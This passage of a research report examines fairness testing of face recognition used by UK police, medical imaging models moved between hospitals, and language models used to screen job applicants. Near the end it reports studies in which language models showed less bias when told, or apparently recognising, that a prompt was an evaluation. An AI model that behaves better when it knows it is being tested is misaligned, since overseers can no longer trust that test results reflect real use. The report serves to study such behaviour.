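| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.1% |
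| White men | 0.0% | 1.9% |

Idemia's differences at this threshold were not statistically significant. When the threshold was set too high, at 7,727, the software found 95% of true matches overall, but 90.2% for Black women and 98.3% for Asian men.

The results are good evidence that the new algorithm is more accurate and more even across groups, but weaker evidence that police will see no gap. An algorithm that makes no errors on easy photographs may still perform differently across groups on hard ones. A gallery of 19 million creates many more chances for a false match to score above 3,051, and a blurred probe image may push a true match below 3,981. Police could then again have to choose between losing leads and accepting false positives that fall more heavily on some groups.

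### Live face recognition and the Essex pause

Live face recognition scans people as they walk past cameras and alerts officers to anyone who resembles a person on a watchlist. Thirteen of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used it as of March 2026, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office. A false alert can lead officers to stop a passer-by.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a more realistic test than those using still photographs. During five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022, volunteers walked past the cameras nearly 4,000 times among ordinary shoppers. The laboratory later ran the recordings through Corsight's software, with a watchlist of about 180,000 custody photographs.

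At a threshold of 55, which some forces have used, the software recognised volunteers on the watchlist 89% of the time. When the volunteers were not on the list, it gave seven false alerts, all for three people: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups and considers the software equitable at this setting, but seven alerts are too few to tell whether it performs equally well across groups.

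A lower threshold produced enough false alerts to show a difference between groups. At a threshold of 50, there were 21 false alerts. The false alert rate was 2.67% for Black women, 0.59% for Black men and zero for White people. The variation between groups was statistically significant. At a threshold of 40, the rate was 10.2% for Black women and 0.24% for White women.

Real watchlists are much shorter, so the laboratory scaled these rates down. It then checked whether the rate for the worst-affected group met police guidance, which suggests that fewer than 1 in 1,000 passers-by should trigger a false alert. With a threshold of 50 and a watchlist of 18,000, the expected rate for Black women is about 1 in 375, so the laboratory considers the system unfair. With a watchlist of 1,800, the rate is about 1 in 3,700 and the system passes, although Black women would still trigger false alerts several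 times as often as any other group. Under this standard, a relative gap is acceptable if errors are rare enough in every group.

At a threshold of 55 and with 18,000 people on the watchlist, the laboratory expects one false alert for every 5,700 passers-by. About 38,000 people passed the cameras at the busiest of the five deployments, which implies roughly seven false alerts in a day.

Conditions affected the results about as much as ethnicity and sex did. The software recognised 84% of volunteers on one day in Oxford Street and 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus. More Black volunteers attended on the Piccadilly day, so the test may overstate how well the software recognises Black people compared with other groups. All five days were bright and sunny, so the test gives little idea of how the software performs on a winter evening.

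Essex Police paused its live deployments after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The force did so before the regulator audited it. The pause continued while Essex dealt with the risk, in contrast to the reversal over the national database.

### Do officers catch the errors?

The laboratory tested only the software. The Home Office argues that officers prevent the software's errors from doing harm, because police treat each result as intelligence rather than evidence, and both an operator and an investigator have to look at it. The department says these safeguards were in place long before the test, and police have since reissued the training and guidance. It also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to check how well the safeguards work.

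Wilding and Boffey report that, as of November 2025, forces knew of no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the national database. But nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match. The inspectors also found that police do not always record their use of face recognition, according to CaraComp, so some errors could go unnoticed.

The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's coverage of them. Some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and that they had to make further enquiries before acting on it. Others knew this but did not always make enough enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers "relied too heavily" on the results and took inappropriate action. Some users also submitted pictures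 that were blurred or showed several faces.

The inspection contradicts the Home Office's claim that investigators always seek other evidence. It does not show how often the checks fail, or whether they fail more often for some ethnic groups. About 216,000 searches a year return a possible match, so even a low failure rate could affect many people. Even if officers missed the same proportion of errors in every group, the groups whose members the software wrongly returned most often would be harmed most.

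The inspectors also found that the gallery contained custody photographs that forces should have deleted, which puts the people in them at risk of false matches.

In 2025 the inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective face searches and to run one before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. In its 2026 report, the inspectorate called for a clearer legal framework. A week earlier, the Home Office had announced plans for an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

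Experiments suggest that even specialists have difficulty checking these results. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. White and colleagues gave professional examiners the eight most similar faces from a gallery of over a million passport photographs, and the examiners identified the right person only about 70% of the time. Clothier and colleagues found that a more accurate algorithm can make the examiner's job harder, because the wrong candidates it returns look more like the person in the probe image. A better algorithm for the national database may therefore not make the officers' review more reliable.

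Argueta and colleagues ran their own experiment on a later check, in which a witness looks at a photo lineup. They recruited 104 students at an American university. Each student studied a photograph of a man, then sorted eight more photographs, four of him and four of other men, until they could separate the two sets. After a one-minute break, the student looked at six photographs one at a time and decided whether any showed the man.

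In most of the lineups, the man was replaced by a lookalike, the person whom face recognition software had ranked as most similar to him in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police mugshots. The other five photographs were the same for all three galleries. Students wrongly picked the lookalike in 8% of lineups with the smallest gallery, 9% with the middle one and 20% with the largest. They correctly picked nobody in 60%, 57% and 38% of these lineups, respectively.

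Students chose the lookalike only slightly more often than each of the other five people, on average, when it came from the smallest gallery, but more than twice as often when it came from the largest. The lookalikes from the largest gallery were also closer matches according to the software, which supports the explanation that searching a bigger database produces more convincing lookalikes.

The study also reports that people who picked someone felt more confident when the lookalike came from the largest gallery, but the evidence for this is weaker. Average confidence for the largest gallery was 6.2 out of 10. The difference from the middle gallery (5.4) was statistically significant, but the difference from the smallest (5.8) was not. The averages also include students who picked one of the other five people instead of the lookalike.

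The experiment used only eight target faces, all of Black men, so it cannot show whether the risk differs between groups. Two of the eight appeared with the largest gallery but not in the first round, which might have affected the comparison. The participants were students who had just studied several photographs, not frightened witnesses who had seen a stranger once. But the national database is hundreds of times larger than the biggest gallery in the experiment, so its closest lookalikes may be more convincing.

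These results matter for the Home Office's argument because a lineup may seem to provide the extra evidence that investigators are supposed to seek. If the software selected the suspect for looking like the culprit, a witness who picks the same person may be responding to the same resemblance. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 addresses this problem by barring police from holding a lineup after a face recognition match unless other evidence also points to the suspect.

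## Experiments that change the test conditions

The National Physical Laboratory tested the UK police software on sharp photographs, but police often search with dark or blurred ones. To find out how blur affects a gap between groups, a tester can blur the pictures, keep everything else the same, and measure the gap again.

### What can differ between a test and actual use

A gap between groups can change because the inputs change, the people change, or the same inputs no longer correspond to the same answer.

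Covariate shift is a change in inputs, such as poorer light, a different camera or a blurred picture. It can widen a gap between groups even if it affects every group equally. Suppose pairs of photographs of the same person have an average similarity score of 80 in group A and 75 in group B, with a standard deviation of 10 points in each group, and the system rejects pairs that score below 60. If scores are normally distributed and blur lowers each one by 15 points, the share of these pairs wrongly rejected rises from about 2% to 31% in group A and from about 7% to 50% in group B.

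| False negative rate | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp pictures | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 points | 2.9 |
| Blurred pictures | 31% | 50% | 19 points | 1.6 |

The difference grows because more of group B's scores started close to the threshold. A tester who looked only at the ratio would think the gap had narrowed.

When the people being tested change, the outcome can become more or less common in each group, which researchers call prevalence shift. This can make selection rates differ between groups even when error rates stay equal. For example, a screening program might miss 10% of sick people and wrongly flag 10% of healthy people in both groups. Where 20% of each group is sick, it flags 26% of each. At a clinic where 40% of one group and 20% of the other are sick, it flags 42% of the first group and 26% of the second.

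A change in the link between inputs and the true answer is often called concept shift. Suppose software predicts who will miss a hospital appointment from how far away they live. If a bus route closes, people without cars will miss more appointments, even though they live no farther away. If one ethnic group owns fewer cars, the software will underestimate that group's risk the most. A tester can detect a change in inputs by comparing old and new inputs, but needs new cases with known answers to detect concept shift.

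(Pfohl and colleagues use some of the same terms for differences between groups within one dataset. Here they refer to differences between a test and actual use.)

### Degraded pictures of synthetic faces

Varying one condition at a time is hard with real photographs, because a tester who wants each face at eleven angles has to find thousands of people willing to pose. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) instead used an image generator called StyleGAN3 to create 50,000 faces of people who do not exist. A second program, FairFace, labelled each face by sex, race and age. After they removed young children and images that the editing software could not handle, about 44,000 faces remained, of which 73% were White, 22% Asian and 5% Black.

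Cuellar and colleagues drew a gallery of 167 faces, in proportions meant to resemble the US population, and searched it with 167 probe images. Of these, 83 were of faces in the gallery and 84 were of faces outside it. They repeated this 256 times with different random draws.

Cuellar and colleagues degraded the probe images by changing one of five factors at a time: contrast, brightness, motion blur, head angle, and resolution. At the lowest resolution, they shrank the image to 1% of its original scale and enlarged it again. They used ArcFace, a face recognition model that anyone can download, and made it process images even when it could not detect a face in them. It returned every gallery face that passed a fixed similarity threshold.

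False negatives rose as the pictures got worse, especially with blur and low resolution. Changes in brightness and contrast mattered less. False positives peaked when the pictures were close to their original quality. Cuellar and colleagues suggest that degradation makes the software rate all faces as less similar, including those of different people, so fewer false matches pass the threshold. In one sentence of their discussion, they write that false positives rise with degradation, which contradicts their results. The highest false positive rate was about a twentieth of the highest false negative rate.

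Errors were generally highest for Black women. Black people, especially Black women, tended to have more false positives, and white men often had the fewest. Asian and Black women generally had more false negatives. As image quality fell, the gaps in false positives shrank and the gaps in false negatives grew. For a police force that searches with CCTV images, a test on clear photographs would therefore overstate the gaps in false positives and understate the gaps in false negatives.

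Cuellar and colleagues nonetheless conclude that face recognition is a useful investigative tool if police validate and regulate it properly. They say that even in the worst conditions, and for the worst-affected groups, it remains much more accurate than many traditional forensic methods. They cite these error rates from earlier studies:

| | Face recognition | Fingerprints | Firearms |
|---|---|---|---|
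| False positives | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1.01% |
| False negatives | 0.06% | 7.5% | 0.37% |

This comparison only weakly supports the conclusion. The face recognition figures come from high-quality images, and Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge that critics have questioned the methods of the studies behind these error rates. The face recognition figures also come from comparing two photographs, whereas police search whole databases. At one false positive per million comparisons, a search of the UK's 19 million custody photographs could return about 19 wrong people.

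The experiment has other limits. Generated faces may vary less than real ones, and the generator's settings favoured faces closer to the average. When a face was in the gallery, its probe image was an edited version of the gallery picture. A real suspect's custody photograph may be years older than the CCTV image, so the experiment probably understates false negatives. Cuellar and colleagues assumed that FairFace's labels were correct, and these can't be checked against self-reported identity because the people are synthetic. They tested only one open model, with a tiny gallery, and never combined two kinds of degradation, although a dark CCTV picture is often blurred as well.

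### The same blur under a different search rule

Blur can also increase false positives. In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) blurred and shrank real mugshots of Black and white Americans, then searched for them with ArcFace and two other open models. Everyone they searched for was in the gallery. With the heaviest blur, ArcFace ranked the wrong person first in more than 1% of searches for both Black and white women. When they shrank the faces to 28 by 28 pixels, the figure for women exceeded 10%. The gap between men and women was much larger than the gap between Black and white people.

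The two experiments differ mainly in what the software does with a low score. In both, degrading the image lowered the right person's score. Cuellar and colleagues used a threshold, so when that score fell below it, the software usually returned nobody, a false negative. Bhatta and colleagues used no threshold and always took the highest-scoring face. Blur hardly changed strangers' scores, so once the right person's score dropped far enough, a stranger came first. Searches in which investigators ask for a fixed number of candidates are closer to the second experiment, so a blurred picture makes the top candidate more likely to be an innocent person.

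Bhatta and colleagues also changed the people in the gallery. Their original collection had about 8,800 Black men but only 2,800 white women, and larger groups contain more lookalikes. When they cut every group to 2,797 people with one gallery photograph each, ArcFace's ability to separate the right person from strangers still varied between groups, but the overall spread was about a tenth narrower. The order stayed the same, with Black men easiest to identify and Black women hardest. O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues had already found in *Demographic Effects on Estimates of Automatic Face Recognition Performance* (2011) that measured accuracy changed substantially when they varied the race of the people used as non-matches.

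### Cameras and skin tone

In 2018, the US Department of Homeland Security began testing how cameras affect these gaps. At its yearly Biometric Technology Rally in Maryland, volunteers pass through commercial face recognition systems much as travellers would at a checkpoint. This is called scenario testing because it tests a complete system with new photographs of real people in a setting designed to resemble a particular use.

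In *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (2019), Cook, Howard and colleagues analysed the first rally. Eleven camera systems photographed 363 volunteers, and one leading algorithm compared the pictures with photographs already on file. The researchers used the photographs on file to measure skin reflectance, which is how much light a person's skin reflects.

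People with darker skin took longer to get through and had lower scores when the algorithm compared two pictures of them. Skin reflectance predicted these differences better than self-reported race. The effect on scores varied between camera systems and was almost negligible for the most accurate one. Since the volunteers and the algorithm were the same throughout, this variation is good evidence that the camera system affects the gap. The evidence that skin tone itself causes the gap is weaker, because nobody can assign skin tone at random and it may be correlated with other facial features.

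Later rallies, which tested many more systems, support the finding. Sirotin and Vemury (2021) examined 148 combinations of camera and algorithm from the 2019 and 2020 rallies, which had 422 and 560 participants. For each combination, they looked for the set of personal characteristics that best predicted the scores. Face lightness was in 61% of these sets, while race was in only 6% and always alongside lightness. Taller people also tended to have lower scores, probably because of the camera's height.

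The age of the gallery photographs also mattered. When they came from earlier days, men had higher scores than women in 46% of the combinations. With good gallery photographs from the same day, this happened less than half as often. Sirotin and Vemury suggest that women's appearance changes more over time than men's. A test that takes both photographs on the same day could therefore miss a gap that appears at a border, where the passport photograph may be nine years old.

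In *Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design*, Vemury and Sirotin (2022) report that they had found skin-tone effects in 85 of 158 combinations by November 2022. The best systems identified more than 98% of people in every group, while the worst had a 10% difference between people with lighter and darker skin. Scores varied with skin tone among volunteers who identified as Black, but not among those who identified as White. Some cameras overexposed or underexposed faces, and the colour charts engineers use to calibrate cameras do not cover the range of human skin tones evenly.

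In the 2020 rally, the best systems worked very well for people of all races without masks, but even the better ones had larger racial gaps when volunteers wore masks, according to AFCEA's *DHS Testing Shows Masks Complicate Racial Picture on Facial Recognition* (2021). In the 2021 rally, only one in four errors occurred at the matching stage, and more occurred while taking the photograph, according to Biometric Update's *DHS biometric rally 2021 results show accuracy gains*. A benchmark that starts with finished photographs leaves out errors that occur when the camera fails to get a usable picture.

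The rally analyses mostly concern two pictures of the same person, so they help explain false negatives. NIST found much larger gaps in false positives. In *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*, Krishnapriya and colleagues studied only Black men, to separate skin tone from other differences between racial groups. The software scored some pairs of different men as very similar. The researchers checked whether darker skin was more common in these pairs than in ordinary ones, and found no clear evidence that darker skin causes false matches. Better cameras may therefore narrow the gap in false negatives but do little about false positives.

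### Whether a fair model stays fair at another hospital

Moving a medical imaging model to a new hospital can change the scanners, the patients and the diagnostic habits all at once. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that are fair at one hospital remain fair elsewhere. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and race and sex together) and six training methods, some of which aim to reduce bias. They then tested the models on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

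With ordinary training, the models missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Such an error would leave a sick patient untreated. Some methods for reducing bias closed the gap between age groups in Boston with little loss of overall accuracy.

The improvement often did not hold at other sites. Models that were more accurate in Boston were consistently more accurate elsewhere, but the same was not true of fairness. Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap at the other sites for each of the 16 combinations of task and patient grouping. It was negative in five, meaning that models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and positive but weak in three more. The correlations ranged from 0.98, for age gaps in detecting fluid around the lungs, to −0.50,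 for gaps by race and sex in detecting a collapsed lung.

One model shows how a gap can appear. Yang and colleagues trained it in California to recognise X-rays with no sign of disease. There, it wrongly cleared sick women and sick men at nearly the same rate, with a difference of 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points. In general, the gap at a new site equals the gap at the old site plus the difference between the two groups' changes:

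new gap = old gap + (change for group 1 − change for group 2)

A developer who eliminates the old gap has dealt with only one part of the sum.

Yang and colleagues then asked which model a developer should choose without any data from the new site. Across 42 combinations of site, task and patient grouping, choosing the model whose internal features contained the least information about a patient's age, sex or race led to smaller gaps at new sites, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original site. The researchers suggest that these models rely less on shortcuts, such as predicting a disease from signs of a patient's age, which may not work at another hospital.

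Removing this information can also create bias. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of removing it. One makes a model's internal features look the same in every group overall, which forces equal selection rates. The other makes them look the same only among people with the same true answer, which forces equal error rates. If 40% of one group and 20% of another are sick, a model that flags the same share of both must make mistakes. Its error rate in each group is at least the difference between the share it flags and the share who are sick, so the two error rates add up to at least 20%.

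Parikh and colleagues tried both methods on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They removed half the positive cases from one group to make base rates differ more. The table shows two of the results. Ranking accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

| | Gap in selection rates | Gap in error rates | Ranking accuracy |
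|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch records, ordinary training | 30 points | 5 points | 90% |
| Dutch records, same features overall | 1 point | 31 points | 71% |
| Dutch records, same features for the same true answer | 27 points | 3 points | 89% |
| Enlarged hearts, ordinary training | 13 points | 9 points | 85% |
| Enlarged hearts, same features overall | 1 point | 5 points | 84% |
| Enlarged hearts, same features for the same true answer | 4 points | 1 point | 84% |

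Making the features look the same overall made the gap in error rates six times as large on the Dutch records but nearly halved it on the X-rays. The X-ray result fits the findings of Yang and colleagues. The method removed only some of the information about sex, since another program could still guess a patient's sex from the X-ray features better than chance. Parikh and colleagues think the benefits in earlier studies may come from removing some of the information rather than all of it. Both methods made the X-ray models' scores less well calibrated between groups.

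In a further test on the tabular records, Parikh and colleagues trained models where both groups had the same base rate, then made the base rates increasingly unequal. For models with the same features overall, the gap in selection rates grew from 2 to 19 points. For models with the same features among people with the same true answer, the gap in error rates stayed small, falling from 5 points to 3. This is encouraging, but the experiment changed only the base rates, and a real hospital would also have different machines and patients with different symptoms.

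*Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* reports that a model for predicting prolonged opioid use became less accurate when researchers moved it to the US veterans' health system, where prolonged use was more common. The gaps between groups of patients also grew, and the groups still differed in ranking accuracy after the researchers retrained the model.

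A model's performance can depend more on the equipment than on the patient's group. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports that a brain-scan model performed about equally well across age, sex and race, but that its performance on two types of scan varied with the make of scanner. Most of the training scans came from Siemens machines. If hospitals in poorer areas used other makes, this difference could produce a performance gap between ethnic groups.

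Few developers check for such problems. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reports that, of 78 studies of AI for fetal ultrasound, 27 tested the software at a hospital that had not supplied training data. Accuracy there was typically about 6 percentage points lower. Only 11 of the 78 studies reported results by characteristics of the mother, and five of those 11 found significant gaps of more than 5 points.

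### Are near-perfect benchmark scores misleading?

Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute argue in *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores* that benchmark results as high as 99.95% give a false impression of how well face recognition works on the street. They make three criticisms of the benchmarks. The pictures are too good, since even NIST's less controlled images come from webcams at service desks. The galleries are too small, with at most 12 million people, when some systems search hundreds of millions of faces. The people tested are also unrepresentative. For example, they say that a National Physical Laboratory test used to justify live face recognition in London included too few teenagers aged 12 to 18 and no younger children, although police stop schoolchildren after matches.

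They contrast the benchmark scores with an independent review of the Metropolitan Police's live trials, which could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct. These figures measure different things, though, and both could be true of the same system. Software that is right about 99.95% of passers-by who are not on a watchlist would still produce 20 false alerts among 40,000 of them. If five people on the list also walked past and the software recognised them all, only a fifth of its alerts would be correct. The benchmark score would be accurate but of little use for deciding whether to trust an alert.

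Cook and colleagues kept the volunteers and the algorithm the same in their controlled test, so they could attribute differences to the camera systems. In a street trial, the light, the crowd and the camera angle all change together, and police rarely know how many wanted people the software missed. Other researchers can also repeat a controlled test. In a presentation on NIST's benchmarks, Grother lists repeatability and large scale among their strengths, along with the use of photographs that developers cannot see, which makes it harder to tune software to the test.

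The Oxford criticism is strongest against people who quote a benchmark score as a prediction of performance in use. It is a weaker argument against controlled testing, because a laboratory can add blur, enlarge the gallery or recruit teenagers. Canmetin and colleagues call for more realistic benchmarks and for researchers to have secure access to data from systems in use. Researchers need that data to find out how many pictures are blurred in practice, since a controlled test can establish only that blur widens a gap.

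### Recording whether a test resembles use

ISO/IEC (2024), the international standard on measuring how biometric performance varies between demographic groups, covers tests of algorithms, scenario tests and evaluations of systems in use. Testers should state which kind they ran and record enough detail for operators to compare the test conditions with their own.

| What to record in the test | What to compare it with |
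|---|---|
| Blur, lighting, head angle and pixels across the face, for each group | The same measurements on a sample of images from actual use |
| Make and settings of the camera or scanner, and how often it failed to get a usable picture | The equipment at each site |
| Sex, ethnicity and age of the people in the probe images and the gallery, and the size of the gallery | The people whom operators search for, and the database they search |
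| Time between the two photographs of each person | The age of the photographs in the operator's database |
| Each group's base rate, and how the tester established the true answers | Recent local cases with known answers |
| Threshold, or number of candidates returned | The operator's current setting |

Bhatta and colleagues point out that software can readily estimate blur and resolution, so an operator could measure both on thousands of past searches.

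The tester should also report error rates for each combination of group and condition. In the example at the start of this section, the false negative rates were 2.3% and 6.7% for sharp pictures and 31% and 50% for blurred ones. If a tenth of the test pictures were blurred, the overall rates would be about 5% and 11%, a gap of 6 points. A police force that knew 60% of its own pictures were blurred could reweight the results and expect rates of about 19% and 33%, a gap of 13 points. If the test had included no blurred pictures, the force could not have made that calculation.

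## Paired-input tests of language models and hiring tools

A paired-input test changes only a signal of who the person is, such as a name or a pronoun, whereas the blur experiments kept the people the same and changed the conditions. A tester might send a screening program the same CV twice, once from David Miller and once from Sarah Miller. If the program invites David to an interview and rejects Sarah, their qualifications cannot explain the difference. Researchers often run these tests on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because employers have begun to use them to sort job applications.

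### From employers to language models

The best-known experiment of this kind tested human employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs in reply to newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, giving each CV a White-sounding or African-American-sounding name at random. CVs with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, and a better CV helped applicants with those names more. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan put the gap at about 3.2 percentage points, on a base callback rate of 6.5%. They also cite a later experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, which found a gap of 1.6 points.

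A tester needs to know the right answers to measure an error rate, but not to run a paired-input test. Nobody has to find out whether an applicant would have done the job well, because the two CVs describe the same qualifications and so should get the same response.

The test therefore measures unequal treatment and provides little information about error rates or outcomes. For example, a program that marks applicants down for career breaks could treat David and Sarah alike and still reject more women. To find that gap, a tester would have to compare selection rates among real applicants, as New York City's compulsory hiring audits do.

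The calculation is simple. In a test of n pairs, let b be the number in which only the White-named applicant gets a yes, and c the number in which only the Black-named applicant does. The gap in selection rates is

gap = (b − c) / n

Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 pairs through GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. It returned a yes for only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and for only the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names.

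Subtracting one count from the other can hide a lot of inconsistency. For another OpenAI model, GPT-oss-120b, the two counts were 1,382 and 1,421. The gap was 0.16 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero, but the two applicants got different answers in nearly 12% of pairs. Some of those differences may be random, since a model can answer the same question differently on another run. Others may be effects of particular names that cancel out across the group.

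### What else a name signals

A name can suggest a person's social class or how foreign they are, as well as their race and sex. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring class from the names, but that finding may not hold for software. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) that their test of language models cannot separate class from race. A model may also fail to infer race from a name, in which case finding no gap is weak evidence of how it treats applicants whose race is clearer.

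Language models may also react to how common a name is. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. These models turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. Wilson and Caliskan added names to more than 500 real CVs, compared the CVs with more than 500 job descriptions, and selected the 10% of CVs closest to each description.

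The models selected significantly more CVs with White names in 85.1% of the tests, and significantly more with Black names in 8.6%. They favored White men's names over Black men's names in all 27 tests that compared them. These percentages don't measure the size of the gaps.

To reflect the make-up of the US population, Wilson and Caliskan had chosen White names that were about five and a half times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names. When they used equally common names instead, the result reversed, with the models favouring Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The first set of names is closer to what an employer would receive, and the second is better for isolating race. A tester who used only one set could have reported a bias in either direction, depending on the set.

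### Why CV-screening tests disagree

Gao and colleagues prompted 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no for one applicant at a time. The jobs were real entry-level vacancies, and each prompt included the company's name, the job title and the location. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Released | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.1 points for White names | 1.9 points for men |
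| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | Not significant | 5.8 points for women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.0 points for Black names | 0.8 points for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | Not significant | Not significant |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 1.6 points for Black names | 0.7 points for women |

None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models less biased first overcorrected and then moved them towards neutrality. That is plausible, but the evidence for a reversal depends heavily on GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model tested from 2023.

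GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was larger than the 1.6 points found among human employers, but the comparison is misleading because its answer was yes for 91% of applicants. Its impact ratio for Black names was about 0.98. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, employers called back fewer than one applicant in ten, so a gap of 3.2 points meant an impact ratio of about 0.67.

Vohra and Ravikiran found even less bias in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They sent the models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medical care, using 12 basic profiles in each field and 40 names. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after a correction for the number of comparisons. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between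 Black and White names was 0.2 points, and the margin of error included zero.

The bias a test finds can depend on whether the model judges people one at a time or side by side. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) describes a study in which the same two models preferred women when choosing among several job candidates but gave women lower salaries when considering one candidate at a time. In Lukk's own experiment, 14 models judged requests for charitable aid. They gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than White claimants on a five-point scale when rating requests one at a time, and placed Asian claimants 0.07 positions lower than White claimants when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical care and did not find it.

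The models also behaved differently when the comparison was obvious. Lukk asked them to divide $10,000 among several people. When the requests differed only in the names, the typical model always split the money equally. When the requests also described different problems, which disguised the test, the average gap between White claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121. The cause of the hardship had a much larger effect. Claimants whose hardship had an outside cause received $469 more than those who had brought it on themselves.

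Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment cannot show whether models ranked applicants equally in the obvious version because they recognised a bias test or because the applications were otherwise identical. The models also ranked applicants equally when they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and they identified those prompts as bias tests too. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested the effect directly and found that telling models a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced bias. However, the bias it measured came from the models' own values and did not concern protected groups.

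Smaller choices in test design also affect the results. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 positions, about as large as any effect of race or sex they measured. One of their checks on prompt wording initially appeared to show a 0.32-point penalty for Black names, but Black names happened to be on weaker applications in that part of the experiment. When they compared the same applications, the difference was 0.01 points.

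Some tests use a CV without a name as the control. A tester who compared only women's names with this control could mistake the effect of having any name for an effect of gender. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that one model scored an underqualified applicant lower when the CV had a man's or a woman's name than when it had none. Another model scored a well-qualified applicant higher when the CV had a name of either sex.

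*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) used real applications for teaching jobs in a large American school district. It found moderate gaps by race and sex that mostly persisted when the researchers changed the application materials or the way they described the task.

### Adding a company's details to the prompt

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked whether models that pass a simple test would also pass a more realistic one. They used 111 to 120 real CVs from people in information technology and gave each CV names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White man or woman. The models decided whether to interview each person.

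Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The shortest said that discrimination was illegal, and the longest was a three-paragraph statement about fairness that warned against favouring any group. With a simple prompt, the models showed little racial bias, as earlier studies had found.

Karvonen and Marks then told the models that the job was at Meta, listed its possible locations, and added a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table shows how many percentage points higher the interview rate was for Black candidates than for White ones, and for women than for men. Each figure is an average over the four instructions, and a minus sign means men had the higher rate.

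| | Race, simple prompt | Race, Meta details | Sex, simple prompt | Sex, Meta details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

When the gaps were substantial, they consistently favoured Black candidates and women. This is still unequal treatment, and a White man whom the model rejected because of his name would have reason to complain. A tester who looked only for bias against Black applicants, which Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers, would have missed it.

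Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the gaps. They removed the phrases, but gaps of similar size remained in the three commercial models. They also found gaps in the same direction when they used details from General Motors and the software company Palantir.

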